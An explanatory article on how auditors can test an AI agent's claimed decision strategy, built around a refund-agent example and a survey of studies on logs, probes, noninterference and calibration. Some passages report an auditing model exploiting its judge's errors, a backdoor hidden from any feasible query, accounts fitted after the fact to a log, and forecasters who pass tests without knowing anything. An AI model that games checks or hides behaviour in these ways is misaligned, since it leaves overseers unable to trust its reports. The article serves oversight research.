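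An agent can sometimes fail the test even if the auditor doesn't know what it wants. In one of the 2011 examples, a person chooses between two actions. The first yields prize A 80% of the time and prize B otherwise, while the second yields whichever prize is left. The person takes each action half the time, regardless of where the prizes are. Someone who prefers A should always take the first action, and someone who prefers B should always take the second. Only someone indifferent between the prizes could behave this way. This method avoids much of the trouble with inferring goals from conduct, but it assumes the agent's beliefs are accurate.

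The auditor also needs many decisions under stable conditions. Caplin and Martin set aside explanations in which people are still learning how the environment works, because their data don't record the order of decisions. A new refund agent that learns from its mistakes could violate the condition in its first month and satisfy it in its second. In Caplin and Martin's experiment, people made many mistakes, but their choices always satisfied the condition.

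### Whether the agent looked carefully enough

The agent that paid everything passed, although it may have ignored a useful alarm. If the operator also claims that the agent gathers information sensibly, the auditor can test that claim by comparing decisions with different stakes.

Suppose the agent handles $90 and $300 claims, 10% of the claims in each group are fraudulent, and the agent can consult the same alarm for both. For $90 claims, consulting the alarm cuts the average cost from $9 to $4.35, a saving of $4.65. For $300 claims, the best policy without the alarm is to review every claim, at $15 each. With the alarm, the agent would pay claims that don't trigger it, and the average cost would fall to $8.55, a saving of $6.45.

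Suppose the log and later outcomes show an agent that sorts $90 claims as well as the alarm allows but sends every $300 claim for review. Both groups pass the action test, but no single cost of consulting the alarm fits both choices. Consulting it is worthwhile for $90 claims only if it costs at most $4.65, and skipping it is sensible for $300 claims only if it costs at least $6.45.

The general condition, "no improving attention cycles", comes from work by Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean in 2015, which Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, set out alongside the earlier test. Let Pₖ be the pattern of actions and states in decision problem k, and uⱼ the values at stake in problem j. The information revealed by the agent's choices in k would be worth

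G(k, j) = Σₐ max_â Σ_ω Pₖ(a, ω) uⱼ(â, ω)

if the agent used it in problem j and chose the best action each time. For any cycle of problems 1, 2, …, J that returns to 1, the condition requires

G(1, 1) + G(2, 2) + … + G(J, J) ≥ G(2, 1) + G(3, 2) + … + G(1, J).

The reason is that in each problem, after subtracting costs, an optimal agent prefers the information it used there to the information it used in the other problems. When the auditor adds up these preferences around the cycle, each cost appears once on each side and cancels, so the auditor doesn't need to know it. In the refund example, the left side is −4.35 − 15 = −19.35 and the right side is −9 − 8.55 = −17.55, so the agent fails the test by $1.80 for each pair of claims.

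The cancellation requires the information to cost the same wherever the agent uses it. If the alarm's supplier charges more for large claims, this agent might be behaving sensibly.

Caplin and colleagues illustrate the condition with an experiment in which people judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls on a screen were red. People were right about 67% of the time when a correct answer earned 5 points and 71% when it earned 40 (each point was a 1% chance of a cash prize). Swapping the levels of care people took in the two problems would gain 0.21 points in the 5-point problem and lose 1.6 in the 40-point problem. This is a net loss, so the data satisfy the condition.

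The same data violate a stricter condition, which requires that a swap produce no gain in any single problem. That condition fits an agent with a fixed capacity for attention, which higher stakes can't increase. Caplin and colleagues rejected it at the 1% level for this task, though not for one in which people judged angles. They also report that the predictions of an algorithm trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays violated the stricter condition but neither of the other two. An operator who says "our agent examines every claim equally carefully" is asserting something of this stricter kind. If the operator is right, the agent should be correct equally often in two groups of claims that differ only in the size of the reward for getting them right.

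### Scoring answers against saved observations

In some tasks, the auditor has everything the agent saw and can calculate the belief the agent should have had. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Choosing What to Observe* for models that read documents by enlarging one region at a time. The test documents had known probabilities for every hidden value, and the auditing program recorded each region the model opened and what the model found there.

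Suppose a form has a field that indicates which of two tables holds the yes-or-no answer. If a reader can open two more regions, it should open the field and then the table the field indicates. If it can open only one, opening the field leaves it guessing, while opening either table gives it a 75% chance of answering correctly. Five open-weight models were each tested on 40 pairs of cases, with a limit of one region in one case and two in the other. None of them ever correctly switched from opening a table under the first limit to opening the field first under the second. Most opened the field both times, a habit that can't be distinguished from planning when two regions are left. GPT-5 mini, tested under a separate protocol, adapted correctly in all 48 of its pairs, so at least one model could do the task.

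In a longer version, three models opened three regions before answering. The program used the saved readings to calculate p, the probability that the correct answer was "yes". The best possible answer is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), and the loss due to the answer itself is how far the model's probability of being right falls below that. The program measured the loss from each choice of region in the same way, by comparing it with the best plan from that point on.

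| Model | Lost on first region (points) | Lost on later regions (points) | Lost on the answer (points) | Answers actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.6 | 24.5 | 5.7 | 53.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.0 | 22.2 | 14.3 | 57.5% |
| MiniCPM-V4.5 | 0.2 | 26.8 | 8.8 | 57.5% |

The models chose well at first but badly once they had to use what they had found. In one recorded run, the first reading indicated which field to open next, but Qwen3-VL-8B opened two others. The evidence was then evenly balanced, so the loss came entirely from its choice of fields, even though its answer was also wrong. Scoring only the answers would have hidden this. It would also have overrated InternVL3.5-8B, which seems to have been lucky, since its answers had an expected accuracy of just 49.7% given its evidence.

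The calculation assumes that the saved readings were the model's only evidence about the hidden values. If so, its choice of where to look gives the auditor no further information about those values and drops out of Bayes' rule. Liu and colleagues warn that this can fail if the model makes extra private observations. The method would fail in the same way if an agent acted on an alarm that the log does not show, and the auditor might mark a well-founded answer as an error.

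Real documents also lack known probabilities, so on 30 scanned forms the researchers could measure accuracy but not exact losses. If an auditor instead estimates the value of each action, and each estimate may be wrong by up to ε, an apparent loss of 2ε or less might not be real.

### The same action after different steps

The decisive information can also be in earlier log entries that the auditor doesn't use. In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for agents that do office work. They wrote 100 sequences of steps that end in a policy breach and paired each with a harmless sequence that ends in the same action.

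In one pair, the agent submits a review form to a marketing partner. In the harmful version, earlier steps have filled the form with customers' identifying details and purchase histories. In the harmless version, it contains only totals and approved fields. In other pairs, the two versions differ in who will receive a message, whether a manager has approved a change, or whether the task has drifted from what the user asked for.

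A language model that saw only the final action and the policy detected 9 of the 100 breaches. It detected 96 when it also had the earlier steps and relevant records, such as approvals, and first worked out the current state from them. In that setup, it also cleared 94% of the matching harmless cases.

Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 9 is partly a result of their selecting cases in which the final action looks innocent. The 96 is more informative, and two people who labelled the cases independently largely agreed with the model's verdicts. Having the earlier steps isn't enough on its own. A rule-based safeguard that could read them but didn't work out the state left 92% of these breaches in place.

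The model in this study received records from the surrounding systems, and the agent may not have seen all of them. Suppose an approval server records "not approved", but the agent never receives that message. Publishing the change then breaks the company's policy, but it is consistent with the stated strategy "I publish when I have no sign that approval is missing". To check that strategy, an auditor needs a record of what reached the agent before it acted.

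## Which claims need experiments as well as a log?

Even a log that records everything the agent received covers only the situations that arose. A strategy also covers what the agent would do in other situations, so an auditor has to create those situations to test that part of the agent's account. The refund agent's claim that it never uses the postcode also needs experiments, because it implies that the agent would have acted the same way with a different postcode, and a log records only what the agent did.

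### How much a clean log rules out

Suppose the log shows 3,000 claims without receipts, and the agent refused them all. If the agent breaks the receipt rule at a rate r, the chance of seeing no breach in n such claims is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at one in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

After about 3,000 clean cases, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the rule less than once in 1,000 claims. The upper limit on the violation rate after n clean cases is roughly 3/n, so a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases.

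This limit holds only if the mix of claims stays the same as in the log. Suppose the agent pays every claim over $500, even without a receipt, and in March only one in 2,000 claims without receipts was that large. A log of 3,000 claims without receipts from that month has a 22% chance of containing none over $500. The auditor's limit would be correct for March, when the agent broke its rule once in 2,000 claims. But if people return expensive gifts in December and the share over $500 rises to one in ten, the agent will break its rule 10% of the time.

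The problem is coverage, the share of relevant situations that occur in the log. The auditor would have noticed the gap by counting large claims separately, because they would have found at most two cases instead of 3,000.

### Where to send the probes

An auditor can fill such gaps with probes, which are situations set up to see what happens. Probes take time and money, so it matters where the auditor uses them. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes a method called CAD for an operator that has logs from an old strategy and wants to know how well a new one, the target strategy, would perform.

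The method looks at pairs of a situation s and an action a. Let d(s, a) be the share of the target strategy's steps that fall on a pair, with later steps counting for less, and let q(s, a) be the same share in the auditor's data, including any probes. The mismatch between them is

Ψ(q) = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a).

Ψ equals 1 when the data match the target strategy exactly. It grows without limit as q approaches zero for a pair that the target strategy uses. Li and colleagues use the term "audit blind spots" for pairs that the target strategy visits often but the data cover poorly. They prove that if the auditor can estimate the shares accurately enough, the mean squared error of the performance estimate is at most a constant times Ψ/n, where n is the number of recorded runs.

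Suppose an old version of the refund agent paid 99% of claims and reviewed 1%, while a new version will pay half and review half. The auditor has 900 old claims and can run up to 100 probes.

| What the auditor does with the 100 probe claims | Reviews in the combined data | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the old version | 1% | 25.3 |
| Copies the new version | 5.9% | 4.5 |
| Reviews all of them | 10.9% | 2.6 |

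Reviewing every probe claim works best because the log already has plenty of payments.

In longer tasks, a probe has to reach a chosen situation through a series of actions, so CAD considers only patterns of visits that some strategy could produce. It estimates from the data how the environment responds to actions, runs a batch of probes, updates the estimate and plans the next batch. The experiments used three batches.

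The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in estimating the target strategy's score. The maze is a small grid, and its logged runs rarely got past a wall. The landing task is to land a simulated spacecraft, and the driving task replays recorded Waymo traffic in a simulator.

| Task | Logged runs | Probes | Logs only | Mostly random or old-strategy probes | Probes that follow the target strategy | CAD probes |
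|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (true score 3.02) | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Landing (true score about 14) | 1,000 | 50 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

In the maze, five well-chosen probes helped far more than the 100 logged runs. CAD's advantage over running the target strategy shrank to almost nothing there as the number of probes grew, but in the landing task with 2,000 logged runs, it was larger with 200 probes than with 10. With 100 probes, running the target strategy did slightly better than CAD in the maze with 200 logged runs and in driving with 500. Even with CAD, the landing estimate in the table is poor, with a typical error of 5.3 on a score of about 14.

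CAD estimates performance and does not test an account. It takes the target strategy's action probabilities as known, but these are what an auditor of an account wants to check. A strategy designed by the auditor chooses the actions during the probes, so the 100 reviews in the refund example would show what reviews cost but not whether the new version reviews half its claims. To test that, the auditor would have to put the agent itself into the poorly covered situations and let it decide.

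An auditor who borrowed the formula for this purpose would also need to change it. If the stated strategy never reaches some situation, d is zero there and the situation adds nothing to Ψ, even though an agent whose account is false might well reach it.

### Payment rates and postcodes

The obvious way to check the postcode claim is to compare payment rates between districts. In this example, 80% of claims from the north are small, compared with 20% from the south.

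| Agent | District | Small claims paid | Large claims paid | All claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the postcode | North | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Ignores the postcode | South | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| Uses the postcode | North | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Uses the postcode | South | 98% | 78% | 82% |

Rates are unequal for the agent that ignores the postcode and equal for the one that uses it. Separating small claims from large ones would solve the problem in this example, but real districts differ in many ways, and the log may not record all of those differences.

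Submitting paired claims that differ only in postcode avoids the problem. For an agent with a fixed rule, one pair with different decisions can refute the claim. (The street name should exist in both districts. Otherwise the agent may object to a mismatched address, which is a use of the postcode but probably not one that anybody was worried about.)

If the agent makes some decisions at random, a single pair of claims is weak evidence. An agent that reviews one claim in five at random will treat two identical claims differently 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The auditor therefore needs many pairs and should check whether the differences mostly go one way. Suppose 32 of 100 pairs differ, and in 26 of those the agent reviewed the southern claim and paid the northern one. If the postcode made no difference, the split would be like that of 32 coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven, in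 either direction, would occur about once in 1,900 times.

The operator can make the test more sensitive by rerunning the agent from the same starting point with the same random draws. A program that never reads the postcode must then make the same decision on both claims. If the decisions differ, the program reads the postcode, though it may still treat the districts equally. For example, it might review northern claims when the draw is below 0.2 and southern claims when it is above 0.8, which gives both a 20% chance of review.

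### Why one run can't break a promise of non-use

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains how such claims differ from ordinary rules. It describes a system by the set of all its possible runs, or traces. A rule like "don't write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, meaning that each run either keeps it or breaks it. The system keeps the rule if every run does. The receipt rule is also a trace property, so one payment can refute it.

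A single run can't show that an agent broke a promise to ignore the postcode. Paying a northern claim is fine if the agent would have paid the same claim from the south, so judging one run requires knowing which other runs are possible. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. A trace property P is a set of permitted runs, while a hyperproperty **H** is a collection of permitted sets of runs. If T is the set of a system's runs, the system satisfies P when T ⊆ P and **H** when T ∈ **H**. Requiring an average response time of under a second across all runs is another hyperproperty, since one slow run may be acceptable if the rest are fast.

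The difference matters when an operator changes an agent after an audit. Removing some of a system's possible runs can make it break a hyperproperty, but not a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. Without the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. An operator that disables some of the refund agent's options would therefore need to repeat the postcode test, even if the change can't make the agent break the receipt rule.

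The example also shows why an auditor should compare probabilities. If the original system picks among its three options with equal probability, its output matches the secret two-thirds of the time, so an observer who sees enough outputs can work out the secret.

### What an outsider can and can't establish

Paired claims work best when the auditor can reset the agent between them. An outsider usually can't, so the agent has already handled the northern claim when the southern one arrives. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) studied this situation for websites, where researchers wanted to know whether Google used people's browsing to choose their adverts.

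They start from noninterference, the standard definition of non-use in computer security. Split the inputs into protected ones, such as the postcode, and all the rest. A system q has noninterference if, for any two input sequences i₁ and i₂,

rest(i₁) = rest(i₂) implies visible(q(i₁)) = visible(q(i₂)),

where "visible" means the outputs that must not depend on the protected inputs. For systems that act at random, the two sides of the conclusion are probability distributions.

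Tschantz and colleagues then prove that an outsider can't be certain either way:

- Any method that ever reports use can be wrong. Whatever outputs the auditor saw, some system would have produced them in that order regardless of its inputs. An agent that pays every odd-numbered claim and reviews every even-numbered one would look biased if the southern claim always came second.
- Any method that ever reports non-use can also be wrong, because some system would have behaved identically so far but would react to a protected input that the auditor hasn't tried.

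Random assignment largely solves the problem of false reports of use. Suppose the auditor tosses a coin to choose the postcode for each of 20 otherwise similar claims, and the agent reviews every southern claim and pays every northern one. If the agent's decisions followed a fixed order regardless of postcode, they would match the coin only about once in a million times. Tschantz and colleagues prove that a system violates noninterference exactly when the protected input has a causal effect on the visible outputs while the other inputs stay fixed, so an auditor can use the ordinary methods of experimental science to test for violations.

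They recommend a permutation test. The auditor assigns the treatment at random, calculates a score for how much the two groups differ, and then recalculates it for every other way of dividing the same results into groups. The p-value is the share of divisions whose score is at least as high as the original.

In their main experiment, five of ten automated browsers visited websites about cars while the other five waited. All ten then collected adverts from the *Times of India* website. There are 252 ways to divide ten browsers into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/252, or about 0.4%. The score was the number of adverts with car-related words, and the effect was significant at the 5% level in 18 of 20 repetitions. When they repeated the experiment with no browser visiting the car sites, one result was significant, which is about what chance should produce.

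The chi-squared test, a common alternative, detected an effect in all 20 repetitions but also detected one 12 times when there was none. It treated every advert as independent, although adverts shown to the same browser tend to be similar. An auditor of a refund agent could make the same mistake by counting fifty messages from one conversation as fifty separate cases.

These experiments test the agent together with everything it relies on. Google might have passed the browsing information to an advertiser, whose response changed the adverts. Likewise, the refund agent might send each claim to an outside fraud-scoring service that uses the postcode. The experiment would detect an effect of the postcode, and the auditor would then have to decide whether "the agent never uses the postcode" also covers the service's use of it.

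Random assignment doesn't help to prove that a system ignores a piece of information. Before choosing the *Times of India*, the researchers had tried the Fox News website, which also carried Google's adverts, and found no effect. Had they stopped there, they might have wrongly concluded that Google ignored browsing history. Tschantz and colleagues say that demonstrating noninterference would require a theory of how the system works and a proof within that theory. Without one, the auditor can only estimate an upper limit on how often the information makes a difference. If 3,000 pairs drawn at random from ordinary claims produce no differences, differences probably occur in fewer than one in 1,000 such pairs. Deliberate concealment makes non-use even harder to prove. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever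 trains a model can plant a behaviour in it that no feasible set of queries would reveal.

### When something else stands in for the postcode

An agent can also pass every paired test by relying on a proxy, which is information that indirectly reveals the postcode. If nearly everyone who collects orders from the Harbour Street branch lives in one district, an agent that reviews all Harbour Street claims is mostly reviewing claims from that district. Changing only the postcode would not change its decisions.

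Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, illustrate the range of cases with a shop that wants to advertise baby products:

- It reads customers' pregnancy status from pharmacy records. An experiment that changes the record can detect this.
- It infers pregnancy from purchases and advertises to those customers. The adverts then correlate with pregnancy, so data on who received them can reveal the inference.
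- It chooses customers by purchases unrelated to pregnancy. This is harmless, even though the shop could have made the inference.
- It infers pregnancy, but also sends the adverts to customers who aren't pregnant and rarely look at adverts. The correlation disappears, although the shop still uses the inference.

The last two cases can look the same in data on who received the adverts. Datta and colleagues tell them apart by searching the program itself for an intermediate calculation whose result is strongly associated with the protected information and influences the final decision. They prove that no definition of proxy use can satisfy a set of natural requirements if it considers only what a program computes and ignores how it is written.

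Their search finds every such calculation of the types it covers, but they tested it on decision trees, linear models and random forests, which, unlike large language models, divide into readable parts. The method also assumes that the operator supplies accurate information and isn't trying to evade detection.

A person still has to decide which proxies are acceptable. The shop may have good evidence of fraud at Harbour Street, and a ban on everything that correlates with postcode could leave the agent with little usable information. So the operator should specify whether "never uses the postcode" also rules out branches, delivery routes and surnames.

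### Which sources does an agent act on?

Operators of language-model agents often make a similar claim about sources, for example that the agent follows the customer's current instructions and ignores notes from strangers. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* by adding a statement to an agent's instructions and changing only the label that gave its source. In one task, the correct action was to exchange an item, and the added statement read "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items". One version labelled the statement trusted and current, and the other labelled it untrusted and external.

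The researchers built 450 tasks and checked three decisions in each: the choice of tool and two of the details passed to it. They ran five open-weight models, which gave 6,750 comparisons. Changing the label changed the decision in 5.4% of cases when the statement conflicted with the correct answer, and in 1.7% when the statement supported that answer.

An agent should treat a trusted instruction differently from a stranger's note, so a changed decision isn't necessarily a fault. With conflicting statements, the switch from trusted to untrusted corrected 4.0% of decisions and introduced errors in 1.2%. The error rates are better evidence of whether the agents ignored untrusted notes. The models made errors in 6.7% of decisions without the added statement and in 9.5% with an untrusted conflicting note, and the rate rose in four of the five models. An agent that ignored such notes would have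 shown no systematic rise.

Liao and colleagues also removed evidence to see what the agents would use instead. In a baggage task, the customer had authorised two bags, but an old saved preference was for four. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, correctly answered two. When the researchers removed the customer's authorisation, it answered four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it answered two again. A log of the original task would have shown a correct answer and no sign that the old preference mattered. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons across four models.

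The percentages don't predict how often deployed agents go wrong, because the researchers deliberately filled the tasks with conflicting evidence. Removing evidence can also leave a task without a clear answer. And the experiment changed a written label, whereas a deployed agent would receive statements through different channels, such as a database or an email.

It can also be unclear which evidence an agent is allowed to use. When three outside annotators labelled part of the data, their agreed labels matched the researchers' own only 79% of the time. An operator that promises to use only "authorised" information should list the sources it means.

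### An auditor with only a customer's access

These experiments require the auditor to know which detail to change. When a company has many rules and the agent holds long conversations, finding a situation in which the agent breaks one can be the harder part. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to look for such situations by talking to an agent as a customer would.

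The agent under test handled flight bookings with eight tools and 20 company policies, such as quoting prices only in dollars and asking for confirmation before changing a booking. The auditing model had access only to the agent's replies, but during training, separate programs checked the full record, including hidden tool calls, and rewarded the auditing model for breaches it provoked. The first breach of a policy in a conversation received full credit, the second received half and later ones received none, to encourage the model to look for new kinds of breach instead of repeating an easy one. Other rewards encouraged it to sound like a real customer.

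Each auditor then held 50 new conversations. Customers whose scenarios were chosen at random and did not adapt exposed breaches of one policy. An untrained model with 30 billion parameters exposed breaches of seven policies, and the best trained models, with 4 billion parameters, exposed breaches of 12.

Some of that success came from judging errors. A language model had judged compliance with four of the policies. Two of the researchers labelled 208 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with only 40%. One version of the auditing model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The judge's count of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a fixed check confirmed none of them. With fixed checks throughout, the best trained models had exposed 11 policies. A 30-billion-parameter model that just played a cooperative customer and completed its bookings exposed 12, so training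 a specialist isn't always necessary.

With a customer's access, the auditing model could provoke breaches but often could not see them. In one conversation, it asked for a flight without naming the departure city. The agent asked for the city, but it had also called the search tool without that required detail. Only the tool record showed the breach, so an outside auditor using this method would still need the operator's records to reach a verdict.

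Even an auditing model trained to find gaps left some of the agent's behavior untested. Over 90% of the agent's tool calls were searches, and it rarely tried to book anything. In one conversation the auditing model kept asking for eight seats, but the agent never attempted the booking, so the conversation didn't show whether the agent would have enforced the passenger limit.

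## Can an agent fit its account to the log, or its conduct to the audit?

Suppose the refund agent's operator writes the account in April, after reading the March log. The operator could write that the agent pays a $40 claim at 9:02 on 3 March, reviews a $35 claim at 9:05, and so on to the end of the month. This account will match the log because it is a copy of it, but the auditor can't use it to predict what the agent will do in April.

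Most accounts written after the fact are less blatant. The operator might write "Review claims that arrive on a Tuesday, mention a gift or follow two earlier claims, and pay the rest." This rule will also fit the log if the operator added each condition to cover a decision that the previous draft got wrong. The auditor has to work out how much of the fit comes from revising the rule to match the log.

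### How many logs can an account of a given length fit?

If the agent either paid or reviewed each of the n claims in a log, there are 2^n possible sequences of decisions. There are 2^k strings of k bits (zeros and ones), so a language the auditor chose before seeing the log can express at most 2^k different accounts of that length. If each account is a fixed rule, it predicts one sequence of decisions for these claims, so all the k-bit accounts together fit at most 2^k of the 2^n sequences.

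If the agent really decides by tossing a fair coin, every sequence is equally likely, and the chance that *some* k-bit account fits the log is at most

2^k / 2^n = 2^(k − n).

(Including all the shorter accounts at most doubles this.)

The rule "Review claims over $50 and pay the rest." has 40 characters, or 320 bits at eight bits each. If it fits 1,000 decisions, the probability of a chance match is at most 2^−680, which is less than one in 10^204. Luck would not explain the match even if the operator had tried every possible 40-character sentence before choosing this one.

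The Tuesday rule has 102 characters, or 816 bits. If it fits a log of 20 decisions, the bound is 2^796, which sets no limit, since a probability can't exceed 1. There are only about a million possible sequences of 20 decisions, and an operator could write out any of them in 20 letters, far fewer than 102. The Tuesday rule may still be true, but its match with this log is no evidence for it.

A short rule can still be impressive if it is occasionally wrong. There are fewer than 2^287 ways to place up to 50 exceptions among 1,000 decisions. If the 40-character rule gets at least 950 of them right, the bound is 2^(320 + 287 − 1,000), or 2^−393.

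But real agents rarely choose each option with equal probability, which weakens the evidence. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out an agent that pays nine claims in ten at random. The most likely log is then all payments and has probability 0.9^n, so the bound becomes 2^k × 0.9^n. For a 40-character account, the bound doesn't even fall below 1 until the log has about 2,100 decisions.

Vague words cause more trouble. "Pay ordinary claims and review unusual ones" is short, but if the operator decides afterwards which claims were unusual, the list of those claims is part of the account, and the auditor should add its length to k.

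Accounts that state probabilities need a further penalty, because "review each claim with probability one half" is compatible with every log. The auditor can add the account's length in bits to −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the actual decisions. If the total is s bits less than n, the number of decisions, the chance that a log produced by coin tosses would let any account score this well is at most 2^−s. When the one-in-five rule is true, it uses about 0.72 bits per decision, 0.28 fewer than a coin toss. A 40-character statement of the rule therefore needs about 1,150 decisions to make up for its own length.

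### Fixing the account first

An operator that fixes its account before the agent acts doesn't face this penalty. There is only one account to consider, so the chance that n coin tosses match it is 2^−n, regardless of the account's length. If the operator had fixed the 816-bit Tuesday rule in February, the chance of 20 random decisions in March matching it would be about one in a million. An operator that wants to keep the account private in the meantime can seal it with a cryptographic commitment.

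The auditor needs to know how many accounts the operator fixed. If the operator fixed a thousand, the chance that one of them matches a sequence of 20 coin tosses is about one in a thousand.

An auditor can still give some weight to an account written late if they test it on decisions that its writer hasn't seen. The auditor could test the April account against the May log, or give the operator only half of the March log and keep the other half for the test. A limit on the account's length is most useful when neither test is possible, and the auditor should set it well below the number of decisions.

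### One decision, one reason

A customer whose claim the agent refuses usually sees one decision and perhaps one reason for it. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to being turned away from a nightclub by a bouncer who rejects people because of their skin colour but gives each of them some other reason, such as white shoes. The person can check that their shoes are white, but not whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

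The paper models a service as a rule that turns a person's details into a yes or a no. The service is allowed to use only some of those details. Whatever it decides about one person, exactly half of the rules that use only permitted details would give the same answer, because reversing every answer turns a rule that accepts this person into one that rejects them. The service can therefore always give a coherent and acceptable reason, and no check on a single decision can expose a false one.

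Each further decision, about a person with different permitted details, halves the number of rules that fit, but some always survive. None survives once two people with the same permitted details get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. They prove that one exists whenever the service's decisions depend on a forbidden detail, so an auditor who tried every possible input would find it. Most services have far too many possible inputs for that. (The proof also assumes that the service, unlike the refund agent, never decides at random.)

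Two decisions can be enough to expose a flaw in a stated reason. If the agent refuses one claim "because it arrived after 30 days" and pays another that arrived after 40 days, the reason was at least incomplete, even if the claims differ in other ways. An auditor with all the decisions and reasons can search for such conflicts, and customers could find some by pooling the answers they received.

To see how hard incoherent pairs are to find, the researchers trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk from a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They treated four of the 24 details about each customer as forbidden. They then took 50 customers, gave each one the forbidden details of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the prediction changed.

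| Detail swapped | Predictions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding a change |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

The last column comes from solving (1 − r)^n = 0.01, where r is the share of predictions that changed. The paper gives higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555, but these correspond to 99.9% confidence instead of the stated 99%. It also seems to have swapped the figures for employment and age.

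Either way, a single customer is unlikely to find a pair of matching claims that were decided differently. An organised auditor could find one, especially if the discrimination is severe. Suppose a service pays 50% of northern claims and 40% of southern ones, and never pays a southern claim that it would refuse from the north. One in ten pairs that match except for region will then get different decisions, so testing 44 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one.

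Filling in a forbidden detail at random, instead of copying it from a real customer, changed more of the predictions (8.1%). But Le Merrer and Trédan note that a service might recognise such artificial profiles.

### Can an ignorant forecaster pass?

An agent may also make estimates about the world, for example that a customer's claim has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. The agent doesn't control whether the customer is honest, so it can't make this estimate true by acting on it. It may still be able to pass the auditor's test.

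A common test is calibration, which requires that about 10% of the claims to which the agent gave a 10% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent, and likewise for every other figure it uses. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about what produces the outcomes can pass this test by choosing forecasts partly at random. Hart (2022) proves in *Calibrated Forecasts* that N³ forecasts are enough to guarantee a calibration error of 1/N, so 1,000 forecasts are enough for an error of 0.1.

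Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this result far beyond calibration. In each period, a forecaster announces probabilities for the next outcome and then sees what happens. After a fixed number of periods, a test passes or rejects the forecaster based on the forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process generates the outcomes. Sandroni proved that a forecaster with no knowledge of the process can then randomize its forecasts so that it passes with essentially the same probability on every possible sequence of outcomes.

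For example, suppose a one-period test rejects a forecast probability of fraud below 10% if the claim is fraudulent and above 90% if it is honest. Someone who knows the true probability fails less than 10% of the time, but someone who knows nothing can say 50% and never fail. In a long test, saying 50% every time would usually fail, so the uninformed forecaster needs a cleverer strategy.

The proof that one exists treats the test as a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes:

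1. Suppose the forecaster knows which random process the opponent will use. Reporting its probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, because the test is fair to people who tell the truth.
2. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy of the opponent.
3. By the minimax theorem, which also settled when no belief can justify an action, the forecaster must have a single random strategy that does as well against all of the opponent's strategies.
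4. That strategy doesn't depend on the process, so the forecaster can use it without knowing anything about the process.

Sandroni uses Ky Fan's 1953 version of the minimax theorem, which allows infinitely many possible forecasts. The proof shows that the strategy exists, but not that it is easy to compute.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, spell out the assumptions. The test has to accept the truth for every possible process within the same number of periods, and it can use only the forecasts made along the history that actually occurred. The forecaster knows the test in advance. (Choosing the test at random doesn't help if the forecaster knows the odds.)

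The earlier tests of a stated strategy still work. If the agent says that it reviews one small claim in five at random, the obvious way to pass is to do so, which makes the statement true of the conduct under test. The theorem applies to claims about things the agent doesn't control, such as its estimates of fraud.

#### Stricter tests

A stricter test requires the forecaster to state a whole theory in advance, giving a probability for the next outcome after every possible history, including those that never happen. Dekel and Feinberg (2006), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, prove that such a test can pass the true theory with certainty, while an ignorant forecaster, however they randomise, is sure to fail on uncountably many sequences of outcomes. Shmaya proved that no test limited to the forecasts actually made can achieve this.

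Unfortunately, this method needs unlimited data, and every real audit ends after a finite number of periods. Olszewski and Sandroni show that, for any test that reliably accepts the truth and any number of periods, an ignorant forecaster can probably avoid rejection for that long, even after stating a complete theory.

Restricting the theories a forecaster may submit works better. Suppose everyone knows that the fraud rate is either 10% or 50%. The forecaster has to name one, and someone who is only guessing can't be sure of being right more than half the time whichever rate is true. The proof fails here because the opponent can toss a coin to choose the rate, and the truthful reply, "either, with equal probability", isn't a permitted theory.

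In a larger example, Olszewski and Sandroni exclude theories whose forecasts stay too close to 50%. To pass, a theory must assign the observed outcomes at least K times the probability that coin tossing would. With enough data, a true theory from the permitted set will probably pass, but whatever strategy an ignorant forecaster uses, there is a permitted process under which the forecaster will probably fail.

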